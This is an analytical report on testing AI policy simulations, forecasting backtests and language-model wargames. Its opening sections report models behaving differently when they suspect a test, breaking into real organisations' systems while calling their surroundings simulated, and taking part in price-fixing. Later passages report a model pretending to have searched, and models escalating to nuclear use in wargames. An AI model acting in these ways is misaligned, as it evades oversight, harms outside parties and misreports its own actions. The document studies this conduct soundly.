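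A model that suspects it is being tested could behave more safely in a simulation than in real use if training has taught it to behave well when someone is checking. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites an experiment in which reasoning about being tested reduced covert actions and removing that reasoning could increase them. Suspicion could also make a model more reckless, because nobody gets hurt in a simulation or because the model produces the misconduct researchers seem to be looking for. Bose cites research in which models carried out harmful tasks up to twice as often when they recognised a prompt as unreal. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises experiments in which the effect varied in size and direction between models, and others in which adding or removing voiced suspicion changed answers little or not at all. Analysts therefore cannot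 correct for suspicion by assuming that real agents would always behave worse than simulated ones, or always better.

Incidents in 2026 suggest that calling an environment a simulation affects how models behave. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed four cases in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. The models had been told that the exercises were simulations without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic later rebuilt part of the most serious case as an actual simulation. Claude Opus 5 took severely harmful actions in 31 per cent of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent, and both took these actions only after describing their surroundings as fake.

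Models' descriptions of their surroundings as simulated only partly explain their reckless conduct. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as simulated despite strong evidence that they were real. When Anthropic replayed the incident with clearer signs of reality, the model's behaviour barely changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified finishing the task. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. Believing that a situation is simulated may therefore lead a model to act recklessly in some cases, while in others the model may use the claim as an excuse. Anthropic also says it should not have inferred so confidently what its models believed from what they said.

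### When the simulated actor is an AI system

The agents discussed so far stand in for people and organisations, but in some governance simulations the actor is itself an AI system. Suppose a competition authority wants to know whether AI agents that set prices for online shops would fix prices together. The concern is realistic, since Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 took part in price-fixing in a business test although it had earlier described the practice as unethical. If the shops use the same model as the authority's simulation, the simulated agents are a sample of the systems being studied rather than stand-ins for people.

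The authority then doesn't need to show that its agents resemble human shopkeepers. *The PIMMUR Principles* excludes studies of this kind from its requirements, and the naming game is informative about language models even if people play it differently. Recall also matters less, because if a pricing agent fixes prices after reading how cartels work, the agents that real shops use may do so for the same reason.

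One simulation can include both agents that represent AI systems and agents that represent people. In Yuan and colleagues' simulated insurance market, the AI agent's mistakes on office tasks were a sample of AI behaviour, while the language model that made the firms' decisions stood in for human managers.

Even a sample can mislead if the deployed system differs from the simulated one:

- **Version.** In Anthropic's rebuilt incident, Claude Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82 per cent of runs and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in 33 per cent. The models in the original incidents also ran without the safeguards that customers get.
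- **Tools.** Real tools fail, return odd results and change things outside the conversation.
- **Incentives.** A shop may instruct its agent to maximise profit and replace it if a rival's agent earns more.
- **Future models.** Next year's pricing agents may notice opportunities, or signs of a test, that today's miss.

### From simulated to deployed behaviour

Williams and colleagues tested this step directly. They took real conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, removed everything after a user's message and had a newer model write the next reply. An automated grader counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies and, after the newer model's release, in real conversations. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

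The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 84 per cent of the time for misbehaviour that became at least 1.5 times more or less common. For GPT-5.4, however, its predictions were no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model. Its worst error was for replies in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but there were 35.2.

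The largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Without those differences, the worst prediction would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Better simulated tools can reduce these differences. In a separate test with coding agents, another model trying to tell real records from simulated ones mistook the simulated record for the real one 11.6 per cent of the time when the tool simulator was basic. The rate rose to 49.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, when the simulator had access to the original records, code and past tool results.

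This is the best available evidence for moving from simulated to deployed behaviour, but it concerns single replies, mostly to individual users. It doesn't show that anyone can predict what happens when hundreds of pricing agents react to one another for months. For that, the competition authority would need evidence on each point where the simulation and real shops could differ:

| Possible difference | Evidence that would support the step |
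|---|---|
| Version | Runs with the exact model, instructions and safeguards that shops use |
| Tools | Simulated records that are hard to tell from real ones, including failures |
| Incentives | Goals, penalties and competitors that match those of real shops |
| Suspicion | A rate close to that in real use, and conduct that stays the same when researchers add or remove signs of a test |
| Interaction | Correct predictions for whole markets, not only for single agents |
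| Future models | Predictions recorded before several releases that beat the assumption of no change |

An invented result shows why the authority should test suspicion by experiment. In 100 simulated markets, agents voice suspicion of a test in 60 and fix prices in 30 of those. In the other 40 markets, they fix prices in four. The overall rate is 34 per cent. If agents in real shops voice suspicion in only 1 per cent of markets, the authority might adjust the estimate:

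0.01 × 50% + 0.99 × 10% = 10.4%

The adjustment is right only if suspicion causes the price-fixing. If agents that would fix prices anyway call the market fake as an excuse, the real rate could still be about 34 per cent. The authority can check this by adding signs of a test to randomly chosen markets and seeing whether price-fixing is more common there.

Rare failures need a different approach, because a simulation may be too small to contain any. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of containing at least one case, and raising that chance to 95 per cent would take about 30 million conversations. Researchers can find such failures sooner by choosing situations likely to provoke them, but to estimate how often the failures would occur in real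 use, they must also know how common those situations are.

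## Testing forecasts against recorded AI policy decisions

Governments keep public records of their decisions on AI, so analysts can compare a simulation's forecasts with what happened. In a retrospective forecasting test, or backtest, they ask for a forecast as if the outcome were still unknown. Suppose a state legislature rejected a bill on AI incident reports on 10 June 2024. The test has four steps:

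1. Choose a date on or before the decision from which to forecast, such as 1 March 2024.
2. Withhold all evidence from after that date, including news of amendments and later commentary.
3. Have the simulation predict whether the bill will pass, whom it will affect and whether they will gain or lose.
4. Score the predictions against the records, and repeat this for many other bills.

The recorded policy decisions serve as held-out data for testing the forecasts. Withholding them from the language model is the hardest step, because analysts can keep a document out of the prompt but not out of the model's training data.

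### Scoring rules and trivial baselines

Plain accuracy is misleading because most bills fail. In a hypothetical set of 100 bills, 20 passed. A federal legislature passed two of the 74 bills it considered, while state legislatures passed 18 of the other 26.

| Forecaster | Right on passed bills | Right on failed bills | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts failure | 0 of 20 | 80 of 80 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.44 |
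| Simulation | 15 of 20 | 60 of 80 | 75% | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Predicts that federal bills fail and state bills pass | 18 of 20 | 72 of 80 | 90% | 0.90 | 0.86 |

Recall is the share of bills with a given outcome that the forecaster got right. Balanced accuracy is the average recall across the outcomes, which for the simulation is (15/20 + 60/80) / 2 = 0.75. Precision is the share of predictions of an outcome that come true. The simulation predicted that 35 bills would pass and 15 of them did, so its precision for passed bills is 0.43. The F1 score combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

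F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

This gives 0.55 for passed bills and 0.83 for failed ones. Macro-F1 is the average of the two, 0.69.

A score means little without the score of a trivial baseline on the same cases. Always predicting failure is more accurate than the simulation, though it requires no knowledge of the bills. Both balanced measures reveal this weakness, but even a balanced accuracy of 0.75 looks less impressive beside the last row, a rule that ignores what the bills contain.

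Forecasts that give a probability can be measured with the Brier score, (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. If 2.5 per cent of bills pass, giving every bill a 2.5 per cent chance scores 0.024 on average, which looks excellent even though the forecasts don't distinguish the bills that will pass from those that won't.

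### The PolicyCast test

*Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* applies this method to PolicyCast, a dataset of 1,260 AI policies and 711 published analyses by law firms, think tanks, news outlets and others. The policies include bills, regulations, executive orders and national strategies. The researchers keep four kinds of label (the recorded answers) apart, because some are more reliable than others:

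| What the label records | Where it comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a bill passed | Official records | Only 99 bills in the test |
| Effect on a named organisation | One person's reading of the policy and cited evidence | Depends on judgement |
| Effect on 34 roles, such as chipmakers | Claude Sonnet 4.5's reading of the expert analyses | Experts' opinions, which a language model interpreted |
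| Effects used for training | Mostly a language model's output, kept if its quotations matched the source | Almost all are benefits |

To see how far people agree, two annotators labelled the same 90 pairs of an organisation and a policy as benefit, harm, neutral or uncertain. They agreed on 72.2 per cent. Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

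Chance agreement here is about 31 per cent, so κ = (0.722 − 0.31) / (1 − 0.31) = 0.60. Only two of the 25 disagreements were between benefit and harm. The other 23 were about whether a policy had a clear effect at all, which PolicyCast's scores for benefit and harm don't measure because they exclude neutral cases.

The test of whether bills pass used 99 bills, of which 38 had passed and 61 had failed. A model that read only the text of each bill reached a balanced accuracy of 0.80. A rule based only on whether a bill was a US federal bill reached 0.86, because Congress enacts few AI bills (14 of 558 since 2015). The model reached 0.89 when it also received a list of events that preceded the bill.

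The 0.03 margin over the trivial rule amounts to only two to four bills, since one more correct answer raises balanced accuracy by 0.013 if the bill passed and by 0.008 if it failed. The list of events may also contain hindsight, since 229 events in the dataset cite analyses published after the date of the bill. An analyst who knows that a bill is succeeding will tend to mention the events that helped it. Scoring the federal bills separately would be more informative, because the jurisdiction rule cannot distinguish between them.

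### Date cutoffs and the score of 0.96

The highest score, 0.96, came from eight agents that discussed each bill for three rounds before a final call to a model combined their views. The discussion may not explain the score, because 64 per cent of the 99 bills were decided before the models finished training, and the training data may have included the outcomes. The records of which models ran and how the researchers selected the bills are also incomplete. A fair comparison would prompt the same models directly, without agents, and use only the 36 or so bills decided after training ended.

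A model's stated training cutoff is not a reliable boundary. *LLMLagBench* (2025) estimated a cutoff of July 2024 for one version of DeepSeek-V3, while the model itself gave September 2023 and its developer gave no date. PolicyCast's tests of who gains and loses start in January 2024 and include DeepSeek-V3. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model's release date is a strict upper limit on its knowledge, provided that nobody later adds newer information to its system prompt.

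Partial knowledge of an outcome can distort a score considerably. Suppose a model with no knowledge of the outcome would give a bill a 60 per cent chance of passing, and the bill passes. Its Brier score would be 0.16. If faint traces of news coverage move the forecast halfway to certainty, to 80 per cent, the score falls to 0.04. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, give the general rule that a model that moves a fraction *w* of the way to the true answer removes *w*(2 − *w*) of its error, so moving halfway removes three-quarters of it.

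Researchers usually look for such leakage by comparing a model's scores before and after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie show that this check can raise false alarms. They scored five leading models only on questions resolved at least 30 days after their cutoffs, and four still did significantly better on the older of these questions. Training data legitimately contains more information about the period just before and after the cutoff, which produces the same pattern in scores as leakage.

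One way to correct for leakage of outcomes into a model's training data is to add a second model whose training ended before any of the outcomes. Suppose the tested model's average Brier score is 0.10 on bills decided before its training cutoff and 0.18 on later ones, while the second model scores 0.17 and 0.20 on the same bills. The tested model got worse by 0.08 and the second by 0.03, so leakage accounts for 0.05, and a fairer score for the earlier bills is 0.15. This assumes that without leakage both models' scores would have worsened by the same amount.

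Agents that can search the web may also find the outcome in their search results, even when they filter by date. According to *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026), about a third of the pages that Google and DuckDuckGo returned under a date filter contained information from after the chosen date. A question can also reveal its own answer. If a backtest in 2026 asks whether a country will license AI developers before 2030, the answer must be yes, because a "no" could not be confirmed until 2030. Paleka and colleagues therefore recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could already have been confirmed.

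### One prompt against many agents

PolicyCast also tests whether separate agents predict the effects of a policy better than a single model does. For 153 policies from 2024 onwards, models predicted which of the 34 roles a policy would affect, and whether it would benefit or harm those it did affect. In one version, a single prompt covered all the roles. In another, a separate agent played each role. In a third, the agents read one another's answers and could revise their own once. These are the macro-F1 scores for benefit or harm:

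| | GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One joint prompt | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Separate agents | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Separate agents after one revision | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Always the more common answer | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

The joint prompt was also better at identifying who would be affected, with F1 scores of 0.31 to 0.39. The separate agents scored 0.25 to 0.28, below the 0.30 scored by a simple method that compares policy wording with role names.

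The researchers think the joint prompt works better because the model can compare all the roles at once. The wording of the prompts could also explain the result. In the joint prompt, the model is told to take the view of a neutral analyst, while each separate agent is told to reason "only from your own interests". A chipmaker's agent may object to a rule that a neutral analyst would expect to benefit chipmakers. The researchers could separate the two explanations by having the model assess one role at a time as a neutral analyst.

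Richer personas did not reliably improve scores. Adding a description of what each actor does, wants and fears lowered the score of DeepSeek-V3's separate agents from 0.61 to 0.45. Adding sixteen labelled examples from earlier policies improved the score in eight of nine combinations of model and method.

Training on past cases helped more. On a separate test with 12 broad groups, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.85 after training, compared with at most 0.67 for the much larger models without it. Some of this gain may come from learning how the automatic labels work. On 260 cases that a person had researched, training raised the small model's average score only from 0.61 to 0.69.

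### What looks like persuasion

Long discussions did not consistently improve the forecasts. Over 20 rounds on 20 policies, Qwen2.5-72B agents that sent messages to chosen partners lost 0.09 in macro-F1, and agents that saw everyone's answers lost 0.04. Agents that debated their opponents kept their original score, mainly because they changed only 4 per cent of their answers. In a larger test on 151 policies, messages raised accuracy but left macro-F1 unchanged or slightly lower for Qwen2.5-72B, because the agents gave the more common answer more often.

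Discussion can still change what agents do, so the researchers examined why. They took 121 cases in which a DeepSeek-V3 agent had accepted a partner's proposal, returned the agent to its earlier state and changed only what it read next. Another model, which did not know which version it was judging, decided whether the agent took the proposed action:

| What the agent read | Share that took the action |
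|---|---|
| No proposal | 5.8% |
| The partner's full pitch | 35.5% |
| The action, named as an available option | 40.5% |

Agents accepted a proposal at least as often when it was only named as when they heard arguments for it. The 95 per cent interval for the effect of the arguments, relative to naming the option alone, runs from −12.8 to +2.5 percentage points, so the arguments might have added a little at most. Without the two comparison conditions, an analyst would see agents accept proposals after hearing arguments and conclude that the arguments had worked.

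Before claiming that a simulated negotiation shows how a government could persuade its rivals, an analyst should separate the effect of its arguments from the effect of mentioning an option. Suppose a simulated China accepts joint inspections of data centres after an American speech advocating them. The speech may have mattered only because it introduced inspections into the prompt. Mentioning an option can also change a real negotiation, but real delegations usually arrive knowing the main options. The analyst should therefore give every agent the same list of options at the start, or run a version that mentions inspections without the speech. If the simulated China accepts inspections equally often without the speech, the simulation offers no evidence about which arguments persuade.

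Agents' accounts of how their positions changed are no substitute for testing forecasts against recorded decisions. In three simulated discussions of the 2022 American controls on chip exports to China, no agent changed its recorded position in ten rounds, although agents in one run reported 13 changes in their written summaries. The coalitions also depended on the instructions. None of the 77 coalitions in the standard version linked American and Chinese actors, but 37 of 72 did when the prompt asked agents to include a partner from the opposing bloc.

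Simulated agents can propose a plausible coalition that misrepresents how the institutions were involved. In a simulation of a 2024 American programme to give researchers computing power, the agents representing NVIDIA and Microsoft each proposed a partnership with the other. Both companies actually contributed separately to the federal programme, which had several other donors.

### A test with newer models

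The models that made PolicyCast's main forecasts are several generations old, and newer ones may use separate agents and discussion better. The closest test with current models concerns a social network's rules instead of AI law. *No Note Is an Island* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied Weibo, a Chinese platform where users can attach corrections to posts. Weibo changed its rules for corrections five times between 2023 and 2025, for example by paying for approved ones. The models read each new rule and the earlier data, then predicted whether four measures of activity would be above, below or close to a statistical projection. The five rule changes, four measures and two time periods made 40 questions.

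GPT-6 Astra answered 66.7 per cent of the questions correctly, while 12 people familiar with the feature averaged 50.0 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 53.3 per cent, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 51.7 per cent and Qwen3.6 scored 39.2 per cent. Always answering "rise" would have scored 40 per cent, slightly more than Qwen3.6 did.

The researchers then had the same models set the parameters of a coded agent-based model of Weibo's users. They calibrated it on the first 10 or 30 days after each change and compared its forecasts with activity in the following weeks. The average correlation between predicted and actual daily activity ranged from −0.10 to 0.16, close to zero. GPT-6 Astra was fairly good at predicting the direction of change when asked directly, but the simulation it helped set up could not predict when activity would rise and fall. This does not test language-model agents, because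 coded rules controlled the simulated users.

### What past decisions cannot test

Fan and colleagues' 40 questions all depend on five rule changes, which gives too few independent cases to rule out luck. If one change raises every kind of activity, a forecaster who guesses its effect correctly gets several answers right at once. Laws overlap too, since legislators reintroduce failed bills and copy one another's. Paleka and colleagues add that linked questions reward gambling. If a close election will decide the fate of 30 bills, a forecaster who answers every question as if one party will win has an even chance of appearing highly skilled.

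A good record on ordinary bills is weak evidence that a simulation can forecast unprecedented events, such as the first licensing regime for AI developers or the first international agreement to pause training. AI progress is also hard to forecast. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, observes that leading human and AI forecasters keep underestimating it. One of Alexander's examples is their summer 2026 estimate that AI had only a 5 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of a short list of famous problems in mathematics, that year. A simulation that predicts how legislators respond to today's AI could fail if AI has changed by the time they vote.

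A published forecast can change the outcome it predicts. If a ministry publicly gives its bill a 90 per cent chance of failing, supporters may lobby harder, and the bill may pass as a result. A law can also change the records that analysts later use to score forecasts. If it requires companies to report incidents, reported incidents may rise even if AI systems have become safer.

Records show what happened after a decision, but not what would have happened without it. Alexander distinguishes an ordinary forecast ("Will the bill pass?") from a conditional one ("If it passes, will incidents fall?") and a causal one ("Will the bill make incidents fall?"). The last two can have different answers. A legislature might pass the bill only after companies have agreed to improve safety, in which case incidents would fall even if the bill did nothing. Policymakers usually need the causal answer, and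 a high score for predicting whether bills pass doesn't provide it.

The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to measure causal forecasting in Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and observe the difference, which they can't do with a real law. These comparisons could show whether a model confuses causes with correlations, but forecasting is easier in a game than in politics.

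### Forecasts registered in advance

A stronger test is to record forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. Paleka and colleagues call this the gold standard, because no model can have been trained on the outcome. The analyst publishes each forecast with its date, the exact model and prompts, a baseline, and a rule for deciding the outcome. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) shows what such a record can look like. It lists forecasts by experts, an online community and three AI systems, and keeps resolved and cancelled questions visible so that nobody can quietly drop the failures. However, one AI system made its forecasts almost six weeks before the experts' deadline, so the experts could draw on later news.

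Current AI systems do well in such tests. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from 2024, a limitation the institute also acknowledges. A live tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus avoids this problem because people and AI systems forecast the same new events. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that ten professional forecasters led the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a gap well within chance. The lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

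Baselines also matter when testing forecasts. On ForecastBench, some questions come with the current price from a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes. Dominus (2026) calculates in *The copier line* that no forecaster, human or AI, clearly beat copying that price.

These results concern systems that collect evidence and estimate probabilities, often by combining several models. They do not show that simulated ministers and companies would forecast equally well. But they set a higher standard for simulations, because an analyst can now get a good forecast by asking such a system directly. For every bill, a ministry should therefore register the simulation's forecast, a direct forecast from the same model and a simple base rate.

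Testing a simulation against future decisions takes a long time. Suppose the simulation and a direct forecast disagree about one bill in five. After 100 bills they will have disagreed on 20, and the simulation must be right on at least 15 of those before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. If the two methods were equally accurate, the simulation would have a 2 per cent chance of doing that well. Few governments decide 100 AI bills a year, and the model may be obsolete before the results are in. In the meantime, tests on past decisions can still rule out simulations that fail to beat a trivial rule even though the model may have seen the outcomes in training.

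## Wargames with human players and with language models

Officials have long used wargames to study how governments would handle an unprecedented crisis, which records of past decisions cannot show. According to *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026), adjudicators in the 1820s rolled dice and looked up results in tables. By the 1870s, many relied on their own judgement because the tables were too slow. Language models can now play the sides, adjudicate, or do both.

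### What human wargames are for

In 1914 a reporter watched officers play a wargame at the US Army War College. The college's journal, War Room (2026), quotes his conclusion that they played not "to see who will win, but to get results and experience".

The standard example of such results comes from the games American naval officers played between the world wars. ARI's *Midway to Milliseconds* (2026) recounts how the officers discovered that aircraft carriers could operate on their own instead of only supporting battleships. In 1942 three American carriers ambushed a Japanese fleet at Midway. The games had given officers an option they could try out at sea, but had not estimated the odds of winning that battle.

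Defenders of wargaming say critics who want statistics misunderstand the method. An essay in War on the Rocks compares these critics to people who criticise a historian for not using regression analysis. Cohen (2026) adds in *Don’t Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* that professional designers study how players reach decisions more than how the game ends.

Suppose officials play a wargame in which an AI system escapes its developer's control, and in the first hour nobody knows which minister may order a data centre to shut down. That finding is useful however the game ends, and a lawyer can confirm it by reading the statutes. Human opponents also think of moves that the planners missed. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that nobody, however careful, can list the things that would never occur to them.

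### What critics object to

Most wargames run only once or twice, and many sponsors pay for only one game. If Blue, the side that usually represents the sponsor's own forces, wins two games out of two, its true chance of winning could still be as low as 22 per cent, because a side with that chance wins twice in a row about one time in 20.

Wargames with human players also vary in ways that nobody controls. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) list the players' backgrounds, how they feel on the day, the adjudicators and the structure of the game as sources of this variation. Some wargames are meant to test hypotheses, as scientific experiments do, but most of those that League and Dawson reviewed had too few control runs and did not properly measure statistical significance.

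Wargames push players to act. Officials who have given up two days for a crisis game rarely spend them waiting, although real governments often wait. The opening scenario can add to this pressure. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* warns that designers tend to favor the worst case because scenarios are costly to build. If a game starts with China committed to war and American forces out of position, the players' choices follow from those conditions.

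The sponsor usually chooses the question, and often the scenario and the players too. Adjudicators may not record why they ruled as they did. From research on wargame failures, Epstein cites the term "hand wave" for this problem, in which umpires lose track of their own assumptions and events break the rules.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

Millennium Challenge 2002 had several of these problems. US Joint Forces Command ran the exercise that summer with about 13,500 participants at a reported cost of $250 million. It combined live troops with computer simulation to test new ways of fighting that the command itself was promoting. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded Red, an adversary in the Persian Gulf. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so that Blue could not intercept them, then attacked first with missiles and small boats. The simulation recorded 16 American ships as sunk.

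The controllers restored the fleet and carried on. They had a reason to continue, since thousands of troops had come for a three-week live exercise. They also restricted what Red could do, for example by making it leave air defences where Blue could destroy them. Van Riper stepped down in protest, and Blue won. In its final report, the command conceded that the restrictions had scripted the ending.

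Red's attack succeeded once, and a computer model calculated how many missiles got through, so the game cannot show how often such an attack would work. It did raise the question of whether a fleet could survive if a weaker enemy struck first with many cheap weapons at once. That question is worth studying, and analysts could do so with data on missile defences, without relying on the game. Blue's victory is not evidence that the new ways of fighting work, because the controllers had guaranteed it. An officer who took it as evidence would be drawing a wrong lesson from a flawed exercise, which ARI calls "negative learning".

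### Human games about AI policy

RAND, an American research organisation, has run one of the largest series of games about AI. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026) describes 26 games held between April 2025 and May 2026 with players from government, business and civil society. The scenarios involved severe economic disruption from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers very quickly. RAND funded the research with its own money, so no outside sponsor had a stake in the findings, but RAND staff wrote the scenarios.

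Agreement across 26 games sounds like strong evidence. The premise of every game, however, was that AI was disrupting the economy, so the players' agreement says little about how likely the disruption is. It says more about what informed people expect to go wrong if it happens. Different claims based on the games therefore need different amounts of further evidence:

| Claim | What the games contribute | What else an analyst needs |
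|---|---|---|
| Informed people see fast job losses as a main danger of AGI | Direct evidence, for these players and scenarios | A check on whether other experts agree |
| No agency has a plan for paying benefits to millions of new claimants | A lead, especially if a player works at such an agency | The agencies' actual plans and budgets |
| Job losses will outpace the government's tools | A reason to ask the question | Labour-market data and economic models |

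RAND's summary opens with a claim similar to the one in the last row, that the disruption "could outpace every tool the government currently has". This is a reasonable warning, but the games cannot establish that it is true.

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game in which teams run governments and AI companies. In 2024 its facilitators described what they had seen in 43 games over four years. Races between the teams were often destabilising, international agreements emerged but proved fragile, and cybersecurity mattered a great deal. These patterns are more interesting than the outcome of one session because they come from many different groups, but those groups all played under one set of rules. If the rules let a team steal its rival's AI, security will matter in most games, whoever plays. A ministry can use the facilitators' observations to choose which weaknesses in an agreement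 to examine, but not to estimate what share of real agreements would fail.

Who plays also matters. In a half-day pilot at Georgia Tech, faculty members played governments and companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They could notice that nobody knew whom to call about a biological attack, but they had no special knowledge of what OpenAI's board would do.

### Crises played by language models

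Computers have been used in wargaming for decades. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) cites a 1979 warning that simulating crisis decisions by computer could mislead policymakers. It also cites a 2021 study that linked computer-assisted wargames to more rational play but more use of nuclear weapons.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the first wargame experiments with language models. Eight simulated nations chose from a menu of actions over 14 turns. In each game, a single model played all the nations, and a separate model described the consequences. All five models tested escalated in some form, often unpredictably. They tended to start arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. The experiment had no human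 players, so it could not show whether people would have escalated less in the same game.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts, playing in teams, with OpenAI models of the time on the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models agreed with the experts on much of the general approach but differed on individual actions, and could be more aggressive. When a model wrote out a team's discussion before deciding, the simulated members agreed with one another to an implausible degree. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. These models are long out of date, but the design remains the best of its kind because it compares teams of real experts with simulated ones on the same decisions.

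Payne's 2026 tournament of nuclear crisis games used newer models and much longer play, with 21 games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models chose from a ladder of 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne described the options in words so that the models had to judge for themselves which were more severe. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), a summary of the results, reports that models used battlefield nuclear weapons in almost every game and threatened a strategic nuclear attack on the enemy's homeland in three-quarters of games. Such attacks were very rare, with a couple happening by accident and one by choice. After a model used a battlefield nuclear weapon, its opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. No model chose any of the eight options for giving ground.

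Win rates differed greatly between open-ended games and those with a deadline. Against the other models, GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but 75 per cent of those with a deadline, in which it sometimes launched sudden nuclear attacks after long restraint. Claude Sonnet 4 won all its open-ended games but only a third of those with a deadline. The scenarios with deadlines also had different stakes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the deadline. To isolate it, Payne would have had to run each scenario both with and without a deadline.

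**Two players or three.** Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, stripped the problem down to two moves, attack or do nothing. The best outcome for a player is to attack while the other does nothing, followed by peace, then by mutual attack, and the worst is to be attacked while doing nothing. Any attack ends the game. Four models (GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, a Claude Sonnet model and a Gemini model) played 20 games in each of four versions, 320 in all:

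| Version | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two players, length unknown, no messages | 65% |
| Three players | 81.3% |
| Two players who know there are ten periods | 100% |
| Two players who can exchange messages | 42.5% |

The 100 per cent follows an argument called backward induction. Neither side can retaliate after the tenth period, so both have a reason to attack in that period. Since peace will end then anyway, they also have a reason to attack in the ninth, and so on back to the first.

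The result for three players is consistent with the theory that a world with several great powers is less stable, but part of the increase in war may arise simply because there are more players who could start one. If each player independently attacked with a probability of 41 per cent, war would break out in 65 per cent of games with two players and 79 per cent of games with three, although no player had become more aggressive. This calculation overstates the effect, because the models differ considerably in how readily they attack and their attacks are therefore not independent. But an analyst should report how often each player attacks, as well as how often war breaks out, before concluding that a third power makes the others more aggressive. The players' written reasoning did shift towards fear of being attacked first, which suggests that some of the increase came from a change in behaviour.

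The prompt also ranks the outcomes without giving them numbers, to avoid tying the results to one set of payoffs, so a player cannot work out how many peaceful periods are worth one successful attack. Most wars in the two-player version began in the first period. Chupilkin recommends such games for testing theories and generating hypotheses, and does not claim that states would behave as the players did.

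The newest test involves single decisions and no opponents. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), produced with the Washington think tank CSIS, tested eight leading models on 151 nuclear policy scenarios. When asked how far to escalate a conflict, some models chose a nuclear option about 23 per cent of the time and others 8 per cent. When asked the same escalation question five times, they gave the same answer every time for only 43 per cent of prompts. They chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of responses when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Adding sentences urging a strike changed the rate by at most about 8 percentage points. The difference between countries could be bias or a sensible response to different situations, and Scale AI says the results cannot show which.

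### Training data or game design

League and Dawson expected escalation when they set up a border crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. In the first case, the players found a way to end the crisis without war after some demonstrations of nuclear weapons. In the second, Red received new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear war followed.

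One possible explanation for escalation is the goals that a game sets. Panda and Reddie (2026) instead argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that the texts used to train models contain much more about coercion and deterrence than about de-escalation, so the models reason accordingly.

The existing experiments cannot decide between these explanations, because they differ in several ways at once:

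| Experiment | Goal | Moves | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | Set by the game | Menu of 30 | Battlefield nuclear weapons used in 95% of games |
| League and Dawson, cases 1 and 2 | Players set their own | Free text | No war |
| League and Dawson, case 3 | Red must win the dispute | Free text | Nuclear war |

League and Dawson's third case makes it unlikely that escalation requires a menu. It does not show that the objective is sufficient, because Red may have kept its new weapons, and the two changes may have worked together. Each case also had only a few runs, and three peaceful games in a row are compatible with a true war rate of 63 per cent. League and Dawson say that their runs cannot distinguish between the explanations.

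Other evidence is mixed. According to Stanford HAI, a research institute, the most escalatory model in the experiment by Rivera and colleagues was the only one not trained with human feedback. Training therefore seems to matter, although this evidence concerns how developers refine a model, not the texts it is first trained on. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* points out that no data exist on fighting nuclear wars. Whatever models have learned about such wars must come from theory, plans and fiction. However, GPT-5.2 showed restraint in Payne's open-ended games and attacked under deadlines with the same training, so training alone cannot explain the difference.

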